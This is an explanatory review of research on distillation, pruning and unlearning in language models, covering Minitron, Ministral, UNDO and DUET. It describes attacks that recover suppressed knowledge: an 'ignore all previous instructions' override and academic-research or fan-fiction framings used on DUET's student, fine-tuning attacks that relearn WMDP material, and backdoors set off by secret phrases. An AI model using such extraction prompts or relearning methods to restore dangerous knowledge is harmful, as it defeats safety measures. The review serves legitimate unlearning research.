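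The method has one teacher generate several datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. Subtracting the base weights from each result gives a list of changes. Let Δ̄ be the average change and S the matrix that records how the changes vary from dataset to dataset. The estimated trait direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / |S⁻¹Δ̄|

Suppose there are three datasets and only two directions matter. The changes are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait direction, and 6, 3 and 3 along a skill direction. The averages are 1 and 4, so the average change mostly reflects the skill. The variances are 0.0067 and 2. Because the two directions vary independently here, applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, which gives 150 for the trait and 2 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely along the trait direction.

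Egan and colleagues used ten tasks, including number lists, code, news summaries and lists of names or minerals. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's changes. In the cases they show, for teachers that loved owls and butterflies, some strength of subtraction removed the preference and preserved performance on the task. Subtracting about five to eight times too much pushed the model far in the opposite direction, and it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Investigators can use this to identify a trait without guessing it first.

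STIFLE always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and that direction could come from anything else that all the datasets have in common. Egan and colleagues used a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, with small LoRA matrices. They also gave the teacher the same instruction for every task, which makes the trait about as consistent as it could be. A trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as a hidden backdoor, would be harder to find, and they leave that case to future work.

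### Traits, facts and what a student can prove

The evidence on subliminal learning supports a much narrower claim than that any data from a teacher can carry any of its knowledge. A preference for owls is a single shift that slightly affects every output, so each of ten thousand lists of numbers contains a faint trace of it. A person's phone number affects the output on only a few prompts, and training on lists of random numbers does little to teach it to a student. Blank and colleagues found that instructions that do not act like a single steering vector fail to transfer. STIFLE would similarly miss a fact because the fact would influence one dataset and not the others.

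Traits and knowledge are not perfectly distinct. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, in which a teacher learned to classify handwritten digits and also had extra outputs that nobody trained. A student with the same starting weights was trained only to copy those extra outputs, on images of pure noise, and acquired some ability to recognise digits. The network was tiny, and digit recognition was the only thing the teacher had learned. Still, the result is a reason not to use a teacher with dangerous skills to train a copy of the same base model, even on harmless data.

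Distillation can show that a model's weights still contain some knowledge, but not that the knowledge has been removed. If a student learns a random table that was in neither its starting weights nor its training text, the teacher must have held that table. But a teacher's knowledge does not always transfer to its student. Tang and Yang's teacher answered 84.6% of questions about 2026 correctly, while its student stayed at about 10%.

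Most of these students also started from pretrained weights, which may already have contained part of any natural fact being tested. Testing on random tables or recent events avoids that problem. He and colleagues started some students from random weights, but those students were trained on text that contained the facts, so we can't tell from their recall how much came from the teacher.

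## What released small models show about lost and kept knowledge

Companies often make small language models by pruning a large one and then training what remains to copy the original. A model with half the weights usually loses some knowledge, even though the developers are not trying to remove any in particular. Their test scores show roughly which kinds are lost. These models are larger and better trained than most models used in laboratory experiments.

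### Cutting a large model and repairing it

*Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA made its Minitron models from Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion weights and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. The researchers ran 1,024 text samples through Nemotron and scored each neuron, attention head and channel (one entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers) by the size of its activations. They then deleted those with the lowest scores. Targeted pruning instead deletes the units that matter most for a forget set.

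To make the 8-billion-weight model, NVIDIA kept all 32 layers of its 15B model but cut the channels from 6,144 to 4,096 and the feed-forward neurons in each layer from 24,576 to 16,384. It then distilled the 15B model into the pruned one, using forward KL and 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA's previous model of that size was trained on 3.8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA then pruned the 8B model to about 4 billion weights and distilled the 15B model into the smaller model.

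| Test | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge (%) | 66.6 | 63.8 | 58.6 |
| HellaSwag, everyday situations (%) | 84.6 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics (%) | 48.5 | 51.3 | 24.1 |
| HumanEval, Python programs (%) | 35.4 | 31.6 | 23.3 |

Knowledge declined gradually as models in this family got smaller, while mathematical ability held up at half the size and then collapsed. MMLU is an imprecise measure of recall, though, because a model can guess or reason its way to some answers.

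In a shorter experiment, width pruning, which makes layers narrower, seemed to ruin the model. The KL divergence between the 15B model and the newly pruned 8B version was 6.33, but distillation on only 1.8 billion tokens reduced it to 0.37. With the same amount of training, the divergence for a randomly initialized model of similar size fell from 12.27 to 2.34. The pruned weights must therefore have kept a great deal that the model's outputs no longer reflected, though this was mostly general language ability, not specific facts.

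Pruning without distillation gave no advantage on MMLU. With equal computing power, a 4B model trained from random weights scored 24.4% and a pruned one with ordinary retraining scored 24.6%, both no better than guessing. Pruning followed by distillation raised the score to 37.8%, or 42.5% with two-stage pruning. Distillation may have supplied facts that the pruned model had lost, or restored access to facts it still held.

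A pruned model's advantage over one trained from scratch shrinks with more training. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared a pruned, half-size version of Llama 3.1 8B with a model of the same size trained from scratch. After 10 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 63.3% on eight tests and the model trained from scratch averaged 46.8%. After 30 billion tokens, the pruned model averaged 69.4% and the other 55.5%.

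Other developers now use the same method. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes two rounds of pruning and distillation intended to retain the larger model's knowledge. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes three rounds that used 1.4 trillion tokens in total and ended with a model of 24 billion weights. *Nemotron-H* (2025) reports that when NVIDIA cut a model from 56 billion weights to 47 billion, the best candidate design depended on whether coding or common sense mattered more. Developers can therefore partly choose which abilities a small model loses.

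### Two models of the same size

Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, pruned Llama 3.1 8B into two models with 4.5 billion weights each. One has narrower layers, and the other has only 16 of the original 32 layers. Both trained on 94 billion tokens. NVIDIA did not have Llama's original training data, so the researchers first fine-tuned the teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 100 billion tokens of their own data.

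On MMLU, the original model scored 65.3%, the narrow model 60.5% and the shallow model 58.7%. On GSM8K, they scored 48.6%, 41.2% and 16.8%, respectively. The two small models had the same size, teacher and amount of training, so the difference in mathematics must come from what the researchers cut. This may be because multi-step calculations need several layers in sequence.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) independently tested the shallow model, measured 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and concluded that distillation alone did not restore this model's reasoning. But after Sreenivas and colleagues fine-tuned both models on mathematics, code and instructions, the shallow one scored 71.1% and the narrow one 79.8%, compared with 83.8% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama. The fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the shallow model still had,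 or taught it again. Either way, the shallow model's low score before fine-tuning was a poor predictor of its score afterward.

Some of the accuracy lost to pruning comes from unfinished answers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) pruned half the weights of a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 54.8%, and the share of answers it completed fell from 91.6% to 72.5%. Forcing the pruned model to give an answer raised its accuracy to 59.4%, recovering about a fifth of the loss without retraining.

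### Facts compared with reasoning

The idea that small models lose facts first goes back to Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*. They pruned six models with up to 33 billion weights without retraining them, so new data could not affect the results. They then asked factual questions with and without a passage containing the answer. Allowing a 5% relative drop in accuracy, they could delete only 30 to 40% of the weights when the model had to rely on memory, but 50 to 60% when the passage was in the prompt. They could delete 70% when the passage contradicted what the model had learned and the passage's answer counted as correct.

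Jin and colleagues found the same pattern in separately trained models of different sizes. Poor recall alone therefore doesn't show that facts were deleted, because a small model may never have learned them.

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison that includes tests of recall without multiple-choice options. The French company Mistral pruned its 24-billion-weight Mistral Small 3.1 to 14 billion weights, distilled, and repeated the process down to 8 and 3 billion, with the 24B model as the teacher each time:

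| Test | 24B parent | 14B | 8B | 3B | Relative change, 14B to 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, facts from memory | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | −21 |
| Natural Questions, facts from memory | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | −27 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | −11 |
| RACE, questions about a given passage | 52.1 | 52.3 | 49.7 | 49.3 | −6 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | −11 |
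| MBPP, short Python programs | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | −12 |
| MathVista, mathematics with images | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | −47 |

The 3B model scored a quarter lower than its parent on TriviaQA but higher on competition mathematics. Pruning cannot explain that gain, but the choice of teacher might. Liu and colleagues found that a teacher already tuned to follow instructions greatly improved a student's mathematics and code but hardly affected its knowledge scores. Comparing the small models with one another is fairer because they share a recipe. In that comparison, recall still fell about twice as much as written mathematics and code, and reading a given passage suffered least. The large drop on MathVista shows that not all reasoning survives equally well.

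Smaller model size does not fully explain the lost facts. In the same evaluation, Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 78.8% on TriviaQA, almost as much as Mistral's 24B parent and more than the 14B student. Among the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B scored 64.0% and Qwen3 4B only 53.0%, but on MATH Qwen scored 40.5% and Gemma 29.4%. Training data and methods can evidently affect recall as much as a large change in size.

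NVIDIA's later models show a similar but less clear pattern. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes pruning a 12B model to 9B to fit on a single graphics card with 22 gigabytes of memory, then distilling on about 480 billion tokens. MMLU fell from 78.2% to 74.5%, while GSM8K barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.4%. A multilingual knowledge test fell by 5.2 points and a multilingual mathematics test by 1.3.

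Performance fell more on hard mathematics. Given 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in a 2024 competition, the larger model solved 17 and the smaller one solved 9. The sample is small, but it suggests that tests made up of easy problems can miss a real loss of reasoning.

The repair step may also favour reasoning over recall. Distillation can make a student that has already had a lot of training learn facts more slowly, as He and colleagues found. Some of the gap between recall and reasoning in these families may therefore come from how developers retrained the models rather than from what they cut.

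### Pruning and unlearning in the same model

A developer may want a model that is compressed and free of certain knowledge. In *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied pruning and unlearning together on Llama 3.1 8B, using TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors. As the share of weights set to zero rose towards 80%, the overall unlearning score fell for every method they plotted.

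That score combines forgetting with usefulness, so a drop does not necessarily mean that knowledge returned. With the NPO method and half the weights deleted, the overall score fell from 0.57 to 0.45 because usefulness fell from 0.47 to 0.31, even though forgetting rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Wang and colleagues interpret the 0.79 as retained knowledge, but on their scale the original model scores 0.06 and a model retrained without the authors scores 0.72, so a higher number means more forgetting.

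The results on dangerous biology are more convincing. Wang and colleagues used Zephyr 7B, which answered 64% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning, and deleted the half of its weights closest to zero:

| Unlearning method | Biology, all weights (%) | Biology, half the weights (%) | MMLU, all weights (%) | MMLU, half the weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 25 | 35 | 43 | 35 |
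| NPO | 27 | 35 | 44 | 38 |
| UNDIAL, which lowers the scores of the likeliest words | 35 | 45 | 48 | 40 |
| SatImp, which concentrates on poorly forgotten examples | 26 | 33 | 54 | 47 |

Pruned models performed better on the biology they were meant to forget but worse on everything else, so a general improvement cannot explain the result. Verbatim recall of news articles also rose, from 0.29 to 0.38 with negative preference optimization (NPO).

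The implications of this result for the weights depend on whether pruning came before or after unlearning, and the paper describes both orders. If pruning came second, the biology knowledge must have survived unlearning, because deleting weights adds no information (the same reasoning applies to rounding them). If pruning came first, the result may only mean that unlearning works less well on a pruned model. The order is clear in one example, where an unlearned model gave the wrong name for an invented author born in Baghdad, then gave the right one after pruning.

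Wang and colleagues' theory deals with unlearning an already pruned model. For a small update, the change in the model's outputs on the forget set is approximately

KL ≈ ½ Σ F_i (Δθ_i)²

Here Δθ_i is the change to weight i, and F_i measures how sensitive those outputs are to that weight. Deleted weights must stay at zero, so they drop out of the sum. If they account for 20% of the total sensitivity, updates of a given size have 20% less effect. Larger changes to the remaining weights can compensate, but they risk more damage to other knowledge.

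The paper's method updates only the 30% of remaining weights with the highest sensitivity, and enlarges those updates. With NPO, it reduced the pruned model's biology accuracy from 35% to 31%, still above the unpruned model's 27%. Testing unlearning only on the full model is therefore not enough if users will receive a pruned version.

### Training on another company's answers

Hard distillation needs only the text a model produces, so outsiders can do it too. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, in breach of its terms of service. Anthropic also called distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and said that leading developers routinely distil their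 own models. Fortune (2026), reporting the accusation, asked where standard industry practice begins.

These figures come from one company's allegation about its competitors, and they measure the amount of text exchanged without showing how much a student model learned from it. If an average exchange had 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a sixth of what NVIDIA used to retrain Minitron 8B after pruning. Text chosen to teach particular skills could still have a large effect. Measuring that effect would require training the same student with and without the text.

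NVIDIA made a similar comparison with synthetic text, replacing 5 billion tokens of web text with synthetic reasoning exercises in the final 100 billion tokens of training for an 8B model. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, rose from 44.2% to 56.4%, while its MMLU score rose only from 72.7% to 73.0%. The exercises evidently improved reasoning, or familiarity with that kind of question, far more than general knowledge. They were not designed to teach facts, so the result does not establish a limit on how many facts text can carry.

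NVIDIA also openly used other developers' models to generate training data. For Nemotron Nano 2, DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers to mathematics, science and coding questions, and a Qwen3 model generated many of the conversations. A released model may therefore have learned from several teacher models, not only the larger model its developer pruned.

### What a lower recall score leaves open

A company that releases a 3B model does not normally also release a control with the same architecture and data, trained from random initialization without a teacher. Without that control, it is impossible to tell how much of a change in score comes from the pruning, the distillation or the new data. Smaller experiments include some of these controls, but they mostly measure broad test performance rather than the loss or retention of individual facts.

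Even with a perfect control, the drop in TriviaQA from 79.3% to 59.2% would not show how many of the missing answers were no longer stored in the weights. The smaller drop on MMLU fits the idea that the model can still recognise some facts it cannot produce, but the two tests cover different material, and a model can gain points on MMLU by guessing. Training the Ministral models on 1 to 3 trillion tokens may also have overwritten facts that remained after pruning.

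The Ministral weights are public, so researchers could look for the missing facts by running Deeb and Roger's retraining test on facts that the 24B parent knows and the 3B model gets wrong.

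## Distilling a model after its knowledge has been suppressed

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues used models small enough to pretrain several times, so they could train a control that released small models lack: a model that never had the target knowledge. They first tested whether a model's weights can keep that knowledge even when its outputs match the control's. They then distilled suppressed models into students with new weights to test whether the students would still acquire the knowledge.

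### Two copies of the same oracle

In the first setup, the target knowledge was Korean. The researchers trained a reference model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle model of the same design on the English alone. In the second setup, the target was multiplication and division. The models had 300 million parameters and trained on English text and synthetic arithmetic problems, which included equations and word problems. The oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

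Two students then learned to match each oracle by reducing the forward KL divergence between their outputs and the oracle's. The training text included Korean in one setup and all four operations in the other. One student began as a copy of the reference model, so it could already read Korean or multiply, while the other began with random weights. In both cases the divergence fell close to zero, and the students' outputs on the target text almost exactly matched the oracle's.

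Lee and colleagues next fine-tuned all three models on the target for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the attacker's best result across them at each point in training. The student that began as the reference model relearned Korean and multiplication much faster than the oracle at every learning rate. The student that began with random weights relearned at about the oracle's speed.

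The two students had the same design, teacher, text and loss, and differed only in their starting weights, so something in the reference model's weights must have survived the distillation and helped with relearning. No test of outputs would have revealed it, because the outputs were nearly identical. The student that started from the reference model's weights met the usual privacy standard almost perfectly, but it kept much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost.

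The student that began as the reference model also had more training in total, because it was pretrained before distillation. More training might help a model learn any new text faster, which could explain part of the gap. Starting a third student from a model pretrained on English and some other language would test this.

### Suppression first, then a new student

Developers don't normally have an oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced it with the reference model after ordinary unlearning, and tried three methods:

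- *Gradient difference* raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- *Maximum entropy* pushes the outputs on the forget set towards the uniform distribution.
- *RMU* pushes the internal signals on the forget set in a random direction.

Suppression was short, taking between 10 and 500 training steps, and used labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The researchers then distilled each suppressed model into a student of the same design with random weights. They call the whole procedure unlearn-and-distil. The distillation used the original pretraining text, without labels marking the Korean or multiplication parts, and ran for as many steps as the original pretraining.

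The three teachers differed widely in their loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity. The reference model's loss was 3.5 on Korean and 4.9 on English. Maximum entropy raised the Korean loss to 12.4 and left the English loss at 5.0. Guessing uniformly over the vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of ln(256,000), or 12.5, so this teacher predicted Korean almost no better than chance. Gradient difference raised the Korean loss above 30 at every learning rate, so its teacher gave the correct next token far less probability than uniform guessing would. RMU damaged English more. Even at its gentlest setting, it raised the English loss to 5.5, while raising the Korean loss only to 7.3.

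Without distillation, all the suppressed models relearned the target quickly. The distilled students relearned it much more slowly, and in some cases their relearning curves were close to the oracle's. The weakest result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the student was still more resistant to relearning than its teacher.

The fine-tuning attack was strong enough to teach the target to a model that had never seen it. In an online discussion of the paper by Lee and colleagues, one of the researchers said that even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% after the attack. A student's score after fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret without the oracle's score for comparison.

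### Why the student doesn't learn Korean from Korean text

About half of the distillation text in the first setup was Korean, and a new model trained on that text in the ordinary way would have learned the language. But in soft distillation, the loss compares the student's predictions only with the teacher's, not with the real next token.

Suppose the prompt is "6 × 7 =", the vocabulary has three answers, and the new student gives each a probability of one third. As in any soft distillation at a temperature of 1, the push on the student's score for an answer is the teacher's probability minus the student's:

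| Answer | Teacher before suppression | Teacher after thorough suppression | Teacher after poor suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 36 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 48 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Push on the student's score for 42 | +0.57 | 0 | +0.07 |

After thorough suppression, the teacher may still have weights that could produce 42, but they do not affect its output, so they do not affect the student either. After poor suppression, training pushes the student slightly towards 42 each time the problem comes up, until the student, like the teacher, gives 42 a probability of 0.40, which makes it the student's most likely answer.

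Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well its teacher balances forgetting against retention. This fits the weaker result for RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, but only 62% of addition and subtraction problems. The maximum-entropy teacher got 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

The new student does learn to recognise the target, because it has to give ordinary predictions for English and nearly uniform ones for Korean. Its predictions on Korean can therefore be closer to uniform than an oracle's, since the oracle was never trained to be uninformative. This difference matters mainly if the aim is privacy.

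### Whether a filter would do the same job

In the online discussion, a critic objected that unlearn-and-distil may be data filtering in another form. The critic argued that a model treated with RMU produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves normally. Distilling it would therefore be much like training a classifier to spot harmful text and leaving that text out of the distillation.

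One member of Lee's team answered that an unsuppressed teacher can leak the target knowledge through harmless text. For example, a company might have a public data centre and a secret one, and a developer might want the student to learn about only the public one. A filter removes every sentence about the secret site but keeps a sentence that begins "The company's data centre is in" and ends with the public location. After the word "in", the teacher gives a high probability to both locations, so the student learns both.

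The group had seen a similar result in a preliminary experiment on simple stories. When they removed the target text from the distillation data but used an unsuppressed teacher, the student still performed well on the target. The same procedure did work in the language setup, where Korean and English contexts have little in common. Filtering therefore seems to be enough when the target appears in distinct contexts, but not when harmless text leads up to the same answers.

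The critic doubted, with only about 60% confidence, that suppression would fix this, because if RMU acts only on text that looks harmful, a teacher treated with it should still leak the secret site in the harmless sentence. The group had not run the experiment but expected small differences on harmless text to matter. The group also argued that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering. The critic replied that a developer could train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to label the rest. That reply seems right about labels, so the leak through harmless text is the better reason to change the teacher.

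### Damaging the old weights instead of discarding them

Training a new student took about as long as pretraining a model. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper version called UNDO, short for *unlearn, noise, distil on outputs*. It suppresses the target, damages a copy of the suppressed model, and repairs the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged one into it. The damage follows this formula:

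θ_student = (1 − a) θ_suppressed + a b N

N is random noise of the kind developers use for a new model's starting weights. The number a sets what fraction of the old weights to remove, and b sets the size of the noise. The student is the suppressed model when a = 0, and a new model with random weights when a = 1 and b = 1.

If a suppressed weight is 0.05 and the noise value is −0.08, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the old weight contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.020 and the noise contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × (−0.08) = −0.0048. The student starts with the sum, 0.0152. This is less than a third of the old weight, but it has the same sign, and most of its value comes from the old weight.

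At these settings, UNDO mainly shrinks the weights, which by itself removes no information. If b = 0 and a = 0.6, multiplying every weight by 2.5 would restore the suppressed model, apart from rounding error. The target knowledge can disappear only if the later distillation overwrites it. Shrinking presumably makes this easier, because a given update changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one, and because the damaged model needs a lot of repair before it works again.

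The results are consistent with this. When Lee and colleagues varied a and b, a had a much larger effect on resistance to relearning and on the amount of distillation needed. Full-strength noise generally did no better than noise at a tenth or a twentieth of that strength.

### How much robustness the extra training buys

To measure the exchange, the researchers placed each treated model on a scale between two others. If P is performance on the target after the attack, the robustness score is

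R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_oracle − P_unlearned)

Suppose an attacker brings a model that was only unlearned to 90% on multiplication, an oracle trained without the target knowledge to 50%, and an UNDO model to 70%. The UNDO model's score is (70 − 90) / (50 − 90), or 0.5. A score of 1 means that it resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. Relative compute is the number of distillation steps divided by the number of steps needed to train the oracle. Distillation stopped when the student had regained 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data.

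In the language setup, robustness rose almost linearly with compute as a went from 0.1 to 0.8. Even a = 0.2 made Korean noticeably harder to relearn. Arithmetic needed more damage, and the gains were worthwhile only from about a = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the oracle with 60 to 80% of the compute needed to train one, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

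In these two setups, UNDO also kept a better balance between forgetting and retention than ordinary unlearning, RepNoise, the sharpness-aware method SAM, and UNDIAL, a distillation method without the damage step. This was true after both 40 and 500 steps of relearning.

UNDO still takes a lot of compute. In the online discussion, the critic pointed out that reaching half of the oracle's robustness took about 30% of the compute of full training, and had hoped to reach nearly all of it with 1%. Lee and colleagues replied that the exact percentages should not be taken as fixed. They said distillation may have been so slow in their experiments because they kept the temperature at 1, and because they pretrained their models only briefly, which made distillation's compute look large by comparison. The critic accepted that an UNDO run using little compute could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

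Others suggested adding the noise only to the weights that matter most for the target. This would require finding those weights, and experiments with planted knowledge give little reason to think that will be easy.

A company that already plans to distil its model only has to add the unlearning step and accept any performance the student loses because its teacher is slightly worse. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal essay by a member of the team, calls distillation an excellent opportunity for a safety intervention.

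### The same method on Gemma

The language models in these experiments were very weak, since a loss of 4.9 on English corresponds to a perplexity of about 140. Lee and colleagues also applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, to suppress the biology and cybersecurity knowledge covered by the WMDP test. They unlearned with maximum entropy or RMU, shrank every weight by a quarter without adding noise, and then distilled.

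The researchers attacked the models produced by UNDO with many fine-tuning runs, varying the text, question format, length and learning rate. In some runs, they shrank the weights slightly and added noise before fine-tuning. This variety mattered because RepNoise resisted several attacks but was much more vulnerable when the attacker disturbed the weights first. UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and both unlearning methods.

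But the treated models scored an average of 4.88 points lower on MMLU. Once Lee and colleagues took that loss into account, UNDO had no clear lead. It was among the best available compromises in biology but only competitive in cybersecurity, and other methods reached a similar balance with less compute.

More damage was not an option, because the model did not recover from it:

| Share of each weight given up (a) | MMLU after distillation (%) |
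|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

Guessing would give a score of 25%. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion on which Google trained the model. In the language setup, a student with a = 0.6 needed about 35% of its pretraining data to recover. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what the researchers used. They also lacked Google's original data, so they used web pages, Wikipedia and synthetic conversations instead.

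Their explanation is plausible, and a developer with the original data and enough computing power could test it. Until someone does, the evidence that UNDO can match an oracle comes from models with 100 and 300 million weights. The Gemma experiment shows a smaller benefit with a noticeable drawback. It also had no oracle for comparison, because creating one would have required pretraining Gemma again without the dangerous material.

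### Later tests of relearning

More recent work has tested related methods at a somewhat larger scale but has not repeated the comparison with an oracle-matched student. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a training stage called UMU after unlearning. In experiments on Llama 3.2 3B with a forget set of 1% of the TOFU questions, UMU reduced recovery even when the attacker could change every weight. This suggests that a model can gain some resistance while keeping its old weights. However, the forget set contained only about 40 questions, and facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

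*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) used distillation to make a model forget visual knowledge. After a relearning attack using 20% of the forgotten images, the model's accuracy on questions about them rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Accuracy recovered more when the attack used more of the forgotten data.

Results like these depend on a well-chosen attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared attack settings on Llama 3.2 1B. A very small learning rate recovered nothing, and a very large one made the model useless. Plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training rule, recovered nothing from any model, while another rule, Adafactor, made all of them useless. Either choice would have made a model that still held the target knowledge look as good as one trained without it. Lee and colleagues partly guarded against this by trying ten learning rates and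 keeping the worst case.

### Distilling back into the same weights

Several unlearning methods use distillation and change what the student model copies, but they start the student from the original model, so it inherits the weights that hold the target knowledge.

The simplest of these methods is UNDIAL, which Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024) designed as a more stable replacement for gradient ascent. It subtracts a fixed amount γ from the model's own score for the token to forget, leaves the other next-token scores unchanged, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. In the earlier four-word example, the scores were 5 for "restaurant", 3 for "bar", 2 for "building" and −1 for "vehicle". With γ = 3, the score for "restaurant" drops to 2, and the target probabilities become 0.21, 0.57, 0.21 and 0.01. Because the target is fixed, training has a definite end point, whereas gradient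 ascent can go on until the model collapses.

In GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million weights, setting γ to 10 cut a measure of reproduced memorised text from 0.202 to 0.019. Average accuracy on six question-answering tests barely changed, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17 to 66. Dong and colleagues use "robust" to mean that training stays stable across settings and repeated requests. With a mild γ, even a student with random weights would learn something about the forgotten word, because the word still has a substantial probability in the target.

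Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, created a teacher by prompting Llama 3.2 3B to answer as if it had never known about the Harry Potter books. They then trained the same model, without the prompt, to reproduce the scores that the prompted version gave to its 1,000 most likely first tokens. The training used 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 32.1 to 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its MMLU score stayed at 61.5%.

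An instruction to ignore all previous instructions overrode the prompt, raising the teacher's score on a larger set of questions from 4.5 to 37.6, but it raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Presenting the questions as academic research or fan fiction worked much better on the student, drawing out the target information in 35.6% of attempts. The student had evidently kept much of its knowledge of the books. Zhong and colleagues did not report a relearning test, which would probably have recovered more.

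They also tried teachers that had forgotten too much. Gradient ascent without a safeguard can reduce the forget score to zero but ruins the model, and a student copied the damage more readily than the forgetting:

| Teacher for Llama 3.2 3B | Overlap on Harry Potter questions | Overlap on other questions | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.1 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Model with the unlearning prompt | 4.3 | 78.3 | 61.5 |
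| Model after gradient ascent | 17.4 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
| Model after gradient ascent, copied on Harry Potter questions only | 18.0 | 77.8 | 57.6 |

In the Korean experiment, the student still resisted relearning even though gradient difference had pushed its teacher far beyond uniform predictions. The results probably differ because gradient difference also trains on the retain set, which left that teacher's English almost unharmed. Extreme responses to the target do little harm to a student if the teacher is still worth copying on everything else.

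Divergence Decoding builds its teacher from three models. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, wanted an 8-billion-weight Llama model to forget some of TOFU's invented authors. They used two small models with 1 billion weights each. One had trained on all the authors and the other only on those to keep. The method corrects the large model's score for each token by the difference between the small ones:

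corrected score = large model's score + α × (score without the target − score with it)

For example, the large model might give a forgotten author's name a score of 6, while the small model with knowledge of the author gives it 5 and the small model without that knowledge gives it 2. With α = 1.5, the corrected score is 6 + 1.5 × (2 − 5) = 1.5. Scores stay the same for words on which the small models agree. The researchers then distilled the corrected outputs back into the large model so that users would need to run only one model.

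On a combined score for forgetting, privacy and usefulness, the three models together reached 0.78, the same as a large model retrained without the forgotten authors. The distilled model reached 0.73, and the best earlier method that changes weights reached 0.67. When the researchers sampled many answers to each question, the distilled model revealed no more than the retrained model. Merchant and Levy found that the distillation gradients reached all layers and were largest in the middle ones, and they conclude that distillation does more than patch the final layers. But the size of a gradient shows where training tends to change a model, and a change to the middle layers can also block a fact without erasing it.

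The small model never saw the forgotten authors, so it is in effect a small oracle, and the large model learns to imitate what a large oracle would output. This closely resembles the first experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which a student that kept its old weights matched an oracle almost perfectly and then relearned the target quickly. Their result predicts that the distilled Llama would do the same, but sampling many answers cannot test this.

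| Method | What the student copies | Student's starting weights | Attempts to recover the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Original model with one token's score lowered | Original | Fine-tuning, by Lee and colleagues |
| DUET | Original model with an unlearning prompt | Original | Adversarial prompts |
| Divergence Decoding | Original model corrected by two small ones | Original | Repeated sampling |
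| UNDO | Suppressed model | Suppressed weights, shrunk and sometimes noised | Fine-tuning |
| Unlearn-and-distil | Suppressed model | Random | Fine-tuning |

### Hidden traits in a partly new student

UNDO's student starts with part of the teacher's weights, so it may inherit hidden traits unrelated to Korean or arithmetic, such as a preference nobody noticed or a backdoor that a secret phrase sets off. A student with random weights could pick up such a trait only from the teacher's outputs, whereas a student with a = 0.6 begins with a shrunken copy of the weights that produce it.

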